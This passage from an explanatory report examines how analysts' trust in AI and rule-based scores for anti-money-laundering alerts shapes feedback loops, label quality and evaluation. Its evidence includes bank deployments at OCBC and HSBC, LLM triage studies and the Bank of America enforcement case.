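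This happens only because analysts are less careful when scores are low. If they missed the same share of suspicious alerts at every score, the model would underestimate the risk in every band but still rank the bands correctly. Studies that add random errors to labels therefore don't test the main danger. For instance, one kind of noise in *AMLgentex* falsely flags accounts connected to known launderers at random, with a probability the researcher chooses.

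Misses may eventually stop rising, depending on how analysts react to lower scores. Suppose analysts recognise about 29% fewer of the suspicious alerts each time the score halves. Recognition in the first band would then fall from 40% to 28%, then to 24%, and eventually settle at 20%, with six reports and 24 misses. If recognition also halved each time the score halved, reports would fall towards zero. Both reactions are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured how AML analysts actually react.

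The two experiments with fraud analysts gave mixed evidence on whether a score makes people miss more fraud. Neither reported misses separately for low scores, where the feedback loop would begin.

### Alerts that leave no label

A suppressed alert has no disposition, so the bank gets no label for it. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. A model tested on released defendants is therefore tested on people whom judges already considered fairly safe.

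Doctors face a similar problem, called verification bias, when only some patients receive a definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart conditions, describes earlier work in which testing a model only on patients with known outcomes substantially biased the estimate of its performance.

A bank gets weaker feedback than a court, which learns whether the defendants it releases return for their hearings. Reviewing an alert produces only an analyst's opinion, so the bank has unreliable labels for reviewed alerts and none for suppressed ones.

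*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains how missing labels change what a model learns to predict. A bank wants to know whether an alert is suspicious, but the model learns to predict whether an analyst would report the alert, given that an earlier score was high enough for someone to look at it.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for missing labels by giving more weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for exact estimates. Among cases with the same recorded facts, whether a case has a label must not depend on its true outcome. Every kind of case must also have some chance of being labelled. A judge can easily violate the first condition by acting on something noticed in court that nobody records. Suppression software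 meets the first condition because it uses only recorded data, but it violates the second because alerts below the cutoff are never reviewed. Reviewing a random sample of suppressed alerts would give them some chance of being labelled.

Without a sample, the bank has to leave suppressed alerts out of the training data or count them as innocent. At the hypothetical bank, only about one in 4,900 customer-months without an alert was suspicious, so counting those as innocent does little harm. In the earlier illustration, one in 200 suppressed alerts was suspicious. Counting these as innocent would add about 25 times as many wrong labels per case, on the kind of activity the model is meant to score. Leaving them out avoids the wrong labels, but scores for low-scoring alerts then have to be extrapolated from high-scoring ones.

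### Tests on past decisions

Researchers usually test a triage model by scoring old alerts and comparing the scores with the analysts' decisions. Eddin and colleagues did this with about half a million alerted transfers between 400,000 accounts. They trained their models on the oldest 60% of the data, chose between them on the next 10% and tested on the most recent 30%.

The test treated SARs as the truth. If a SAR included a transfer, the test labelled both accounts suspicious for that day, even if one belonged to a shop that had innocently received the money. This labelling creates linked pairs of suspicious accounts, so the test may exaggerate the value of inputs based on links between accounts.

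The basic model caught close to 80% of suspicious accounts while letting through 20% of the false alerts. Adding the number of other accounts that each account and its contacts dealt with raised the share caught by 11.6 percentage points, to roughly 91%. Also adding the distance to known suspicious accounts brought the total gain to 15.5 points, but this assumes, unrealistically, that every disposition is known by the next day.

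Eddin and colleagues also tested delays of up to a month. They trained one model to predict the missing labels and fed its predictions into a second. With a seven-day delay, these predictions improved on the basic model by 6.4 points, but they added nothing once the model had the counts of contacts. A bank could leave them out, which would remove one way for old mistakes to spread.

If a bank uses such a model to suppress alerts, the suppressed alerts get no labels for the next round of training. In the earlier illustration, that would be about 16,000 of the 20,780 alerts. If the bank only used the model to order the queue, and staff worked through all of it, every alert would have a label.

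Jullum and colleagues tested which examples a bank should use to train a model. They used data from the bank DNB from April 2014 to December 2016, and treated a transaction as suspicious if DNB had reported it to the authorities. The training data included 603 reported transactions, 13,782 that analysts had investigated but not reported, and an equal number of ordinary transactions that nobody had investigated. Both unreported groups were treated as legitimate. The test data covered the final six months and contained 147 reported transactions.

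The table uses AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen reported transaction above a randomly chosen unreported one. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | AUC, all transactions | AUC, alerts only | Share to review to find 95% of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.907 | 0.822 | 31.5% |
| No unreported alerts | 0.852 | 0.706 | 37.3% |
| No ordinary transactions | 0.872 | 0.819 | 45.2% |

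The model was much worse at telling one alert from another when its training data left out the alerts that analysts had not reported, apparently because it had learned to separate alerts from ordinary transactions. Its average squared error on alerts was 0.655, compared with 0.047 for the model trained on all three groups. Giving every alert a 50% chance of being reported would have produced an error of 0.25, so the model must have given very high probabilities to many alerts that analysts had not reported.

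A bank worried about careless closures therefore can't safely discard every closure. However, the test also counts every closure as correct, so a model scores better by repeating analysts' mistakes, and the result could exaggerate the value of including closures.

With all three groups, DNB would have needed to review 36% fewer transactions than under its existing process to find 95% of the reported ones. But the bank had reported only transactions that its existing alerts had caught. If the model gave a high score to a launderer those alerts had missed, the test counted that as a false alarm.

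Insurance data have the same weakness. Goldar and colleagues trained models on claims to Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer. Fremtind settles 99.9% of claims without an investigation. A claim counted as laundering if Fremtind had denied it and reported the customer for suspected laundering, which happened in 148 cases. The best model placed nearly two thirds of these among the 2 to 6% of claims it ranked highest. Its training data included suspected insurance fraud as well as laundering, which gave it many more examples.

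Goldar and colleagues also recognised that the number of investigated claims could change with staffing, regulatory pressure or investigators' priorities. A model might then learn to identify busy periods instead of suspicious claims. They reduced this risk by removing legitimate claims from periods with few investigations. This corrects for changes in how many cases investigators opened, but not for how carefully they examined each one.

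A simulation's designer knows which payments are criminal, and so can measure how much a test based on confirmed labels misses. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) simulates payments to test an AML system, and only 14.5% of its criminal payments receive a confirmed label. Payments designed to evade detection are confirmed about half as often as standard ones, so a model gets about half as much credit for catching each of them. The test could therefore rank a model that is unusually good at catching these payments below a worse one.

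Tests on past decisions also can't show how analysts will react to a new score. The analysts at DNB made their decisions without one, and replaying their alerts assumes they would decide the same way with one. Once the bank introduces a score, that score may influence the decisions the bank collects. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the general difficulty that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. A bank's first test of a score may therefore be more informative than later tests, even if those use more data.

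### Simulated analysts who follow the score

Another approach is to simulate the analysts too. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) includes 50 artificial fraud analysts that review applications to open bank accounts. The applications are also artificial, but they imitate real data, and each is labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Although the analysts look for fraud rather than money laundering, the job is similar.

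Each analyst's chance of error depends on the facts of the application and on a model's score. If only the score mattered, the chance of accepting a fraudulent application would have the form

chance of a miss = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*kM* − *b*)),

where *M* runs from −½ for the lowest score to ½ for the highest, *b* sets the analyst's general tendency to miss fraud, and *k* sets how strongly the analyst follows the score. With invented values of *b* = −0.4 and *k* = 2, an analyst misses 65% of fraud at the lowest score, 40% at the cutoff (where *M* is zero) and 20% at the highest.

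One group of analysts in *FiFAR* follows the model's score much more closely than the standard group does, although the two groups have similar average error rates. Alves and colleagues measured the cost of mistakes by counting one missed fraud as about 19 wrongly rejected applicants. The model alone had a cost of 918. When they assigned some applications to analysts at random, the standard group reduced the cost to about 738, but the group that followed the score reduced it only to about 815. That reduction was little more than half as large, presumably because these analysts often made the same mistakes as the model. A bank that measured only each analyst's average accuracy would not notice this difference.

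Analysts who follow the score are also easier to predict. When up to half the applications could go to analysts, the researchers reduced this group's cost to about 784 by assigning cases according to each analyst's likely mistakes. With a mixed team, random assignment worked better.

The size of these effects depends on how the researchers designed the simulated analysts, whose trust in the score cannot grow with experience. Alves and colleagues warn that artificial analysts cannot replace data on real people. *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) simulates users who accept or override AI advice in healthcare, cybersecurity and networks of connected devices, but not in finance. Neither these simulations nor the tests on past decisions measured changes in real analysts' trust.

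### Language models that triage alerts

Language models could change the feedback loop because they can use past cases without retraining. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested a system that collects evidence about an alert, such as transactions, customer details, bank policies and similar past cases. A language model then recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert, and cites evidence for its recommendation. Software checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates the model states match them.

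The system also runs counterfactual checks, which change a fact or remove a piece of evidence to see whether the recommendation and reasons change accordingly. If the model's stated reason for escalating the bakery was that the deposits were just below the reporting limit, the check might change that pattern and run the alert again.

Torres and colleagues used artificial data, mainly 20,000 alerts generated from a statistical model of a Danish bank's records. They took the labels in this data as the truth and assumed that alerts labelled suspicious should be escalated.

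| System | Escalations that were right | Suspicious alerts escalated | Citations that exist | Correct reaction to removed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 18% | 78% | – | – |
| Model of the transaction network | 46% | 71% | – | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 62% | 39% |
| With evidence retrieval | 49% | 73% | 96% | 57% |
| With retrieval and counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 98% | 76% |

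The full system made far fewer false escalations than the simple rules, but it missed 25% of suspicious alerts, compared with 22% for the rules. It did only slightly better than the network model, and the paper gives no margins of error for that difference.

Almost all of the AI system's citations existed, but about a quarter of the time it did not respond properly when the researchers removed important evidence. An analyst who checked the citations would usually find them in order, even when the recommendation didn't depend on them. About 12% of the sentences in the system's explanations also contained details that the cited evidence did not support.

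The counterfactual checks compare the language model's reaction with that of a set of rules or a second model trained on existing labels. If those labels come from careless decisions by analysts, a recommendation could pass the check because it matches past mistakes.

No analysts took part, so the test can't show whether these explanations would help people notice a wrong recommendation or make them more likely to accept it. Torres and colleagues suggest running such a system alongside a bank's normal process before analysts use it. They also warn that results from artificial data may not carry over to a real bank. *TRACK* (2026), which describes another AML model, similarly cautions that artificial labels may lack the errors and reporting delays of real ones.

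Using similar past cases could make the feedback loop much faster. A wrongly closed alert normally affects a score only after the bank retrains the model. If the language model can look up past closures as precedents, a wrong one can influence the next similar alert as soon as the bank adds it to the case file. The reuse of past clearances already features in an enforcement case against Bank of America.

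## What banks, analysts and supervisors report about systems in use

A few banks have published results from systems that score real alerts. Most of these figures are self-reported, and they cover the number of alerts and reports but not trust, so trust has to be inferred. Interviews address trust more directly, but most of the people interviewed are managers and supervisors who do not review alerts.

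### Money-mule alerts at OCBC

A money mule is someone who receives the proceeds of a crime in their account and passes them on. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, researchers at OCBC, a Singapore bank, describe a system for finding mules. A model scores each customer, and a second program picks out the ten facts that most affected the score. A language model then turns those facts into a short narrative for the analyst. The paper covers one month of live use by three full-time analysts. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

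| | Previous rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 211 | 302 |
| Share confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
| Alerts confirmed | about 129 | about 269 |
| Alerts not confirmed | about 82 | about 33 |

Analysts confirmed about twice as many mules and handled fewer than half as many false alerts. But no control group kept working with the old rules, so a wave of fraud that month could explain some of the increase. The researchers also write that analysts reviewed 100 cases a week for four weeks, which would make 400 alerts, not 302.

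The analysts saw the narratives before they confirmed the alerts. If an analyst confirmed a doubtful case because of its narrative, the yield would rise even though the alerts were no better. Police orders to seize a customer's money would be a more independent check. OCBC used such orders for some of its training labels, but the 89% figure is based on analysts' decisions.

OCBC's 89% yield also changes which mistakes analysts are likely to make. At a typical bank, where about one alert in 26 is real, analysts may stop taking alerts seriously. At OCBC, an analyst who confirmed every alert without reading it would be right about nine times out of ten, and would have little reason to look for the 11 innocent customers in every hundred flagged.

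The yield doesn't measure how many mules go undetected. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100. In tests on past data, the cutoff caught 82% of known mules, but those tests included only cases that somebody had reviewed. If 0.5% of 20,000 unreviewed cases were mules, the analysts would miss 100 a week, which is more than they confirm.

### What OCBC's analysts said about the narratives

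An early version of the system showed analysts a chart of how much each fact had changed the score, but they found the charts slow to interpret. The researchers concluded that an accurate model was not enough to get analysts to use it. Analysts preferred the narratives, which they said helped them judge whether an alert was plausible before a full investigation and showed them warning signs they didn't usually monitor.

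Analysts also saw a use for the narratives when a customer looked suspicious but had moved little money. They could watch such a customer for a few weeks, and they said flagged accounts often turned bad in that time. Watching these customers gives analysts a rare chance to learn whether a score was right. To learn how much the score added, they would also have to watch some customers with low scores.

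The narratives contain errors. Before choosing a language model, OCBC had evaluators rate the output of three models on 20 alerts. The chosen model received 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for completeness. Common errors across the three models included exaggerating how much a fact had moved the score, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio of money coming in to money going out.

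All 20 of those alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the evaluators never rated a narrative about an innocent customer, where a convincing story would do the most harm. OCBC also asks the language model for red flags that explain the score but not for innocent explanations, so analysts have to think of those themselves.

One published narrative describes a customer as having "been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests that someone may be misusing established accounts. The number could be how long the customer has been with the bank, or it could be the customer's age, which influences the model's scores more than any other fact. If it is the age, the suggestion makes no sense. The analyst confirmed the alert, perhaps correctly, because the narrative also mentioned a surge in payments. The researchers report no test in which they gave analysts wrong narratives, so it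 is unknown how often analysts would notice one.

In the experiments with medical students and fraud analysts, explanations made people follow wrong advice more closely or feel more confident without deciding better, which gives some reason for concern about OCBC's narratives. OCBC's analysts may do better because they can look up the customer's transactions. But the narratives also gave them a quick sense of whether an alert was plausible, which could discourage them from checking those transactions.

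### HSBC's system built with Google

HSBC has published the best-known results for AI in transaction monitoring. In *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, May (2023), one of the bank's heads of financial crime, says the system HSBC developed with Google Cloud identifies two to four times as much suspicious activity as the old rules and raises 60% fewer alerts. HSBC compared the 12 months after launch with the 12 months before. It adjusted for seasonal changes and left out the first month, when a backlog could have distorted the result.

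If both figures are right, the share of alerts that led to something suspicious rose five- to tenfold. The same change at the hypothetical bank would raise the share of true alerts from 3.8% to between 19 and 38%. Guo and Yang's model predicts that analysts' trust in alerts would rise considerably after such a change, though slowly for those who remember the old system. HSBC has not published any measurement of whether its analysts' trust rose.

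A comparison of two years can't separate better alerts from a change in how analysts treat them. Analysts who have heard that the new alerts are much more accurate may report a case they would have closed a year earlier. That could explain part of a fourfold increase, though probably not all of it. The years may also differ in other ways. The system went live for retail customers in Britain in the second half of 2021, so the previous year fell during the pandemic, when many people used their accounts differently.

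HSBC's descriptions of the results also vary. In *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, the 60% fall is in false positives instead of all alerts. The two versions are close, but they can't both be exactly right. Suppose four of 100 old alerts were true. If total alerts fell by 60% and true ones doubled, there would be eight true alerts and 32 false ones, so false alerts would have fallen by two thirds, from 96.

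HSBC also describes what it found as "financial crime", which sounds more certain than suspicion. *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025) quotes Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, as saying that the bank found more than twice as many suspicious activity reports (SARs) as it had with its rules. The reported increase in crime found is therefore probably an increase in the bank's own reports.

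### Outside accounts of HSBC's results

Outside accounts add detail but don't include an independent test. Katkov (2023), in *HSBC*, profiled the system for the research firm Celent, which had given the bank an award for it. His figures come from HSBC. He reports that the bank won't launch the system in a new country until a trial there shows that it outperforms the existing one, but he doesn't include the trial results.

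*Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a paper from Hong Kong's banking regulator, HKMA, describes an unnamed global bank whose system has the same name as HSBC's and nearly the same results. HKMA repeats the 60% and two-to-four-times figures and adds that investigations became about 50% faster, but it reports no test of its own. The bank had to show several regulators that detection would be at least as good as before, and their reviews may have been more demanding than any published evaluation.

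Jersey's regulator fined HSBC's branch there £2 million over failures to monitor transactions between 2019 and 2023, according to Investment International's *Jersey regulator fines HSBC Bank £2m for failing to monitor transactions*. The article does not identify the software, so the failures may not have involved this system.

Ranatunga's account also shows that HSBC first used software to score the alerts its rules had raised and decide which ones a person should see, and later made the model the main detector. When the software wrongly suppressed an alert about a launderer under the earlier design, the bank still had an alert that someone could examine later. A launderer missed by the newer system has only a low score, like millions of other customers. The bank's trust that customers without alerts are legitimate therefore depends almost entirely on one model.

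Katkov reports that HSBC expects the share of alerts that end in a suspicious activity report to keep rising as analysts' decisions feed back into the model. Because the model is trained on those decisions, the rise could mean that it detects suspicious activity better or only that it imitates the analysts more closely.

### Other systems in Hong Kong

HKMA describes a large bank whose model rated 42% of customers as high risk when its rules had rated the same customers as medium risk. The bank escalated 70% of these customers for investigation and ended its relationship with 40% (it is unclear whether this is 40% of all these customers or of those investigated). The bank counted this as successful detection, but it had investigated these customers because of the model's rating and then decided itself whether to keep them. Investigating some customers whom both the model and the rules rated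 as medium risk would have shown how many of those the bank would also have dropped.

Better screening of applicants could make a bank's alerts seem less trustworthy. A digital bank began to check the photographs people submit when they open accounts, looking for the same stranger or room in the background of several applicants' pictures. Its monitoring alerts fell by 25%, largely because it was turning money mules away before they became customers. To use invented numbers, if 30 of every 100 alerts had been true and the screening prevented 20 true alerts and five false ones, analysts would find only ten true alerts among the remaining 75, or 13% instead of 30%, even though the bank was stopping more crime.

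HKMA also surveys adoption and says a majority of Hong Kong banks reported using AI in risk or compliance work, but only a few described it as supporting decisions rather than just speeding up the work. The banks had a reason to appear active, because they were answering a regulator that had asked them to study AI and whose enforcement head tells them that "standing still is not an option". Their answers also cover only what they have installed and don't measure whether analysts trust it.

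### AI investigation agents in 2026

HKMA reports that banks mostly use the newest AI to summarise cases, sort alerts and draft narratives, and that very few use autonomous agents in detection. The FIS agent does the first kind of work. The Paypers reports that FIS made the agent available to all US banks in October 2026, while Amalgamated Bank was still installing it.

Besides the 98% saving on Level 2 investigations, Amalgamated projects that the agent will cut the time for a first review by more than 90% and the time to draft a SAR by more than 80%. The bank calculated these figures by comparing its current work with what it expects the agent to do. They do not cover how its analysts behave with the agent.

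If a first review now takes twenty minutes, a 90% saving leaves the analyst two minutes to read the agent's summary, open at least some of the linked records and decide whether to agree. The fraud analysts in the earlier experiments needed about a minute to decide on a single card payment. FIS requires an analyst to confirm every closure, but the confirmation is a real check only if the analyst has time to find a reason to disagree.

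FIS says the agent can tell a seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits deliberately kept below the reporting limit, which is the distinction at issue in the bakery's alert. With an ordinary score, the analyst could add information the model lacked, such as the bakery's Christmas trade. The agent may already have accounted for that trade and recommended closing the alert because of it. That leaves the analyst to check whether the explanation is true, for example whether the bakery deposited this much last December.

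HSBC plans something similar on a larger scale. In June 2026, it announced that it would use AI agents from Google to detect financial crime earlier, and said it expected to intervene twice as fast when it finds a risk. HKMA supports using agents alongside investigators, but lists over-reliance among the risks that banks must be able to show they manage.

### Barriers to trust in interviews with bank managers

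Managers tend to say that trust depends on understanding. For *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring*, Turksen, Benson and Adamyk (2024) interviewed 12 people in September and October 2022, for an hour to an hour and a half each. Seven were managers responsible for AI at large Ukrainian banks, two worked at Ukraine's central bank, and three managed technology companies in Estonia, Poland and Ukraine that build these monitoring systems for banks.

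Most of the managers saw no reason for banks to avoid AI. Yet the banks mainly used rules and simple statistical models to monitor transactions, because laws and sanctions lists changed so often that their own staff needed to alter the system quickly. The managers also mentioned cost, the size of possible fines, and users who don't understand how a model reaches its results. They were especially wary of models from outside companies, which they could neither inspect nor easily change. All agreed that a model for monitoring transactions should show employees why it flagged something.

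One large bank released new monitoring rules at least every two weeks. Frequent changes keep the system up to date but make it hard for analysts to learn how much to trust it. An analyst who reviews 100 alerts a week at the hypothetical bank would see about eight true ones between releases, too few to tell whether the new version is better than the previous one. Ukraine was at war during the interviews, so its banks may have had to change their systems unusually often.

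Turksen and colleagues also report that employees who handle AML work are usually very positive about AI, provided they understand how it works and how well. The reason given is that employees, as well as the bank, are responsible for mistakes. This is the most direct claim about analysts' trust in the interviews, but the researchers heard it from managers. The study also mentions the concern that the software might replace analysts, and an analyst with that worry would have good reason not to tell a manager.

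### What explanations are for

*Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) covers AML systems at two banks. One bank gave investigators a list of the facts that had contributed most to each alert. The other used a model to reduce false alerts from its rules, and trained its investigators to understand the model's output. This second bank had introduced more complex models despite difficulties with explanation.

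This seems to conflict with OCBC's experience, where analysts made little use of an accurate model until they got better explanations. But a bank's decision to install a model is different from an analyst's decision to pay attention to it. Managers can approve a model based on its test results. Analysts may never see those results, so they have to judge the model by whether its reasons make sense to them.

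In *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, Gerlings and Constantiou (2022) found that what people involved in monitoring need from explanations depends on who is liable. They also found that this changes between augmentation, where software helps a person decide, and automation, where it decides alone. For example, an investigator who closes an alert might need reasons that relate to the customer. If software closes it, the managers who approved the software might need evidence about thousands of closures.

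Gerlings and Constantiou also conclude that explanations suited to the context can help with audits and may reduce bias in an investigator's judgment. The audit benefit is more plausible, because an auditor who opens a case a year later needs to know what the analyst saw, and a stored explanation provides some of that. The experiments on explanations offer little support for the claim about bias.

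For *AI is Entering Regulated Territory*, Bertrand, Eagan and colleagues (2024) held workshops in which 13 supervisors (officials who check whether banks comply) and six banking professionals worked through scenarios. The researchers identified AML obligations that are hard to reconcile with an opaque model, and seven things supervisors need before they can accept a bank's justification for using such a model. They treat explanations as possible evidence for that justification, which raises the question of whether the explanations are reliable.

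A narrative can therefore be useful to an analyst but too inaccurate for a supervisor. OCBC's analysts liked the narratives even though the numbers were sometimes wrong, because the general story still helped them start an investigation. A supervisor who wants to know why the model flagged a customer can't rely on a narrative that exaggerates one fact's influence tenfold.

### False alarms in cybersecurity

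Security analysts who watch for attacks on computer networks also work with alarms that are mostly false. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21. Participants said their tools produced very many false alarms, which people had to check by hand. They attributed most of these to what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation.

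The bakery's alert fits this description. The structuring rule correctly detected ten cash deposits below the limit, and the analyst closes the alert because the Christmas trade explains them. Analysts who see it this way could trust the rule to find such deposits but not to identify criminals, which is about the right level of trust. They are also less likely to conclude that the software is broken.

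Analysts risk accepting a familiar explanation automatically. A launderer who owns a bakery can deposit more cash in December, just as an honest baker would. Security analysts can often find out whether activity was harmless by asking a colleague whether they ran a certain program, and the colleague usually has no reason to lie. A launderer does have a reason to lie, and will tell the bank that the deposits came from Christmas sales.

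### When the score is easier to defend

Fear of blame could also lead analysts to follow a score, which this section has so far treated as a sign of trust. The people Turksen and colleagues interviewed all knew that their banks could be fined if a system missed a risky payment. A bank faces much less risk from an unnecessary report, partly because it must keep SARs secret from the customers they describe, so an innocent customer is unlikely to find out and complain. This imbalance encourages defensive reporting, or filing a report mainly to avoid blame.

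An individual analyst has a similar calculation to make. Suppose that after reviewing an alert, the analyst thinks it has a probability *p* of being suspicious. Escalating it costs the analyst *E* in extra work. Closing it wrongly brings a penalty *P*, such as a lost job, but only if someone discovers the mistake, which happens with probability *h*. An analyst who cares only about these personal costs escalates when

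*phP* > *E*, or equivalently *p* > *E*/(*hP*).

With invented values of $50 for *E*, $50,000 for *P* and 2% for *h*, the cutoff is 5%. If a low score halves the penalty, because the analyst could point to it if the closure turned out to be wrong, the cutoff rises to 10%. If a high score doubles the penalty, because the analyst would have ignored a clear warning, the cutoff falls to 2.5%.

| Score | Penalty for a discovered mistake | Escalate if *p* is above | Alert with *p* = 7% |
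|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | 5% | Escalate |
| Low | $25,000 | 10% | Close |
| High | $100,000 | 2.5% | Escalate |

The evidence about the customer and the analyst's opinion of it are the same in every row. The low score changes the decision only because it makes a mistake easier to excuse. An analyst who thinks the score is worthless would still follow it, so a bank can't tell from its records whether its analysts trust the score or are protecting themselves. The feedback loop in retraining can also occur without over-trust, because a closure made for self-protection becomes the same training label as any other.

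Better records could strengthen this effect. The FIS agent logs its recommendation, its reasons and the analyst's final decision, so auditors and examiners can see when an analyst disagreed with it. In *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, the lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau (2026) warn that banks' AI fraud alerts may become evidence in civil lawsuits as the alerts become more precise. A bank that expects this has another reason to discourage staff from closing high-scoring alerts.

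Fear of blame may also lead analysts to write more than a case needs. FinCEN estimates that documenting a decision not to report takes longer than making the decision. That time may be well spent, since a good record helps the next person who reviews the customer. But a system that drafts the record would remove some of the work of closing an alert, and could make analysts more willing to close cases that they used to escalate because both options took a lot of writing.

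Liability could instead make analysts more careful, as the Ukrainian managers' account suggests. Staff who have to answer for a mistake have a reason to learn where the system fails. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what reviewers look for. Agreeing with the system is always safe if an auditor checks only that the file contains a recommendation and a matching decision, but it offers less protection if the auditor examines the customer's transactions and asks whether the decision was reasonable. None of these interviews or deployment reports measured how the threat of blame changes analysts' decisions.

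Accounts of who is responsible also differ. HKMA says boards and senior management remain responsible when AI influences a decision, while Amalgamated's operations chief says investigators remain accountable for the final decision. Both can be true, but managers choose the software and decide how much time each review gets. An investigator who must answer for a case after two minutes with the agent's summary can escalate whenever there is any doubt or take the quicker option of accepting the recommendation.

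## Enforcement cases: what misplaced trust looks like in a bank

Enforcement cases are as selective as the results banks publish, because regulators publish orders about monitoring systems that failed, while banks tend to publish results from those that do well. The cases can't show how common a failure is, because they leave out banks whose cutoffs were well placed. They also describe what institutions did, but rarely what anyone there believed. However, they can include internal tests that few banks would choose to publish, because regulators can demand them.

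The most detailed case concerns Bank of America and its brokerage subsidiary, Merrill Lynch. For years, both relied on a program that did not refer low-scoring customers to investigators, while their own tests showed that some of those customers should have been reported.

### The penalties

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2026) fined Merrill $7.5 million for failing to file suspicious activity reports between April 2020 and September 2024. Merrill used its parent's monitoring program but remained responsible for its own reports. It had already settled two similar cases, in 2017 and 2023, and settled this one without admitting the findings.

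On October 13, 2026, FinCEN imposed a much larger penalty of $1.2 billion on Bank of America, according to The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026), an analysis written for lawyers. That sum includes $750 million for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A separate settlement over sanctions cost another $11.6 million. Unlike Merrill, Bank of America admitted that it had willfully broken the main US anti-money-laundering law from January 2018 to July 2025.

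In *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, Crowley and Priamursky (2026) say it is unclear whether AI was involved, and describe the bank's systems as following fixed rules that its investigators had programmed. The case is still relevant to AI scores, because the bank used a number to decide which activity a person would examine.

### How the Event Processor opened a case

The program was called the Event Processor. It collected alerts from automated monitoring and from employees who referred customers. It combined related alerts into an "Event Group", usually covering one customer, and gave the group a score. A group that reached 20 points became a case and went to an investigator. Nobody investigated a group with fewer than 20, although new alerts could still raise its score.

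If a group of alerts had not become a case after 13 months, the program retired the 13-month-old alerts and formed a new group from the more recent ones. The table uses invented points to show how this could have worked for the bakery.

| Month | What happens | Points | Group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert for cash deposits just below the reporting limit | +8 | 8 |
| 6 | Alert for round-number transfers abroad | +7 | 15 |
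| 12 | A teller refers the customer | +4 | 19 |
| 14 | The first alert retires | −8 | 11 |

By month 14, the bakery has raised suspicion in three ways and no investigator has looked at it. It now needs nine more points, and the points for its transfers abroad will soon expire too. A launderer who never reached 20 points within 13 months could have used the bank indefinitely without an investigation.

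Whether a group became a case depended on how many points each warning sign earned. The Legal 500 reports that the bank's tests repeatedly found high-risk factors that earned only one point, so a group would have needed 20 of them to become a case. According to Crowley and Priamursky, the bank gave signs of structuring no points for certain exempt customers, so no number of those signs could have opened a case. FinCEN says the cutoff was "initially set by stakeholder judgment".

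Investigators saw only the groups that reached 20 points. If they filed SARs on about 42% of those cases, like the 13 banks in FinCEN's earlier estimate, they would have had good reason to think the program chose its cases well.

### What the bank's tests found

Bank of America and Merrill regularly sampled groups below the 20-point cutoff and estimated how many would lead to a SAR if investigated. The SEC found that these tests had shown high SAR yields for certain groups since at least April 2020. The Legal 500 gives yields of 38 to 45% for groups just below the cutoff. Bank of America was therefore leaving out groups that were about as likely to lead to a SAR as a typical case investigated at the 13 banks.

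Some groups below the cutoff even had higher yields than groups above it, so the scoring ranked some groups in the wrong order. If groups with 19 points have a yield of 35% and groups with 20 have a yield of 36%, the ranking is fine and the bank only has to decide where to set the cutoff. But if groups with 15 points have a yield of 45% and groups with 25 have a yield of 30%, the points are wrong. Lowering the cutoff would then bring in the missing groups along with many less useful ones, so changing the weights would be better.

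The bank changed the weights in 2021, lowering more of them than it raised. With a fixed cutoff, lower weights have the same effect as a higher cutoff. If every weight fell by a tenth, a group with 22 points would drop to 19.8 and no longer become a case. The bank described the purpose as "case load reduction" and treated some loss of SARs as "permissible".

Any cutoff misses some suspicious activity, so accepting some misses isn't wrong in itself. But a bank has to decide how many it can tolerate and then check whether it stays within that limit. For most of the period, Bank of America had no objective limit of this kind, so it could call a level of misses "permissible" simply because it reduced the workload.

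### The repeated test in 2023

In 2023, one of the bank's tests again revealed gaps. The bank's global head of financial crimes at the time told a senior manager to repeat the test, and the conclusion of the second test was that the Event Processor was "working as intended".

Repeating a test can be reasonable, for example if the first sample was too small or somebody made a mistake. But repeating only the tests with unwelcome results makes a faulty system more likely to pass. Suppose a faulty system has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the bank repeats each failed test once and keeps the better result, its chance of passing rises to 36%. The chance rises further if the person repeating the test knows which result their boss wants.

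The second result could also have misled people who had no part in it. A director or an auditor who read only that the program was working as intended would have had what looked like a good reason to trust it. It isn't clear from the published accounts who received the report or whether they believed it. But people in a bank can come to over-trust a program this way without misjudging the evidence in front of them, because somebody else has chosen what they see.

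The reassuring result did not settle the matter for long. In December 2023, the bank lowered the cutoff.

### What lay below the cutoff

After the change, the bank reviewed groups that had previously scored too low and found that it should have filed nearly 8,900 more SARs, covering almost $4 billion. At Merrill, the activity included cash transactions that appeared to be structured, large transfers in round amounts, and transactions by customers who had been the subject of earlier SARs.

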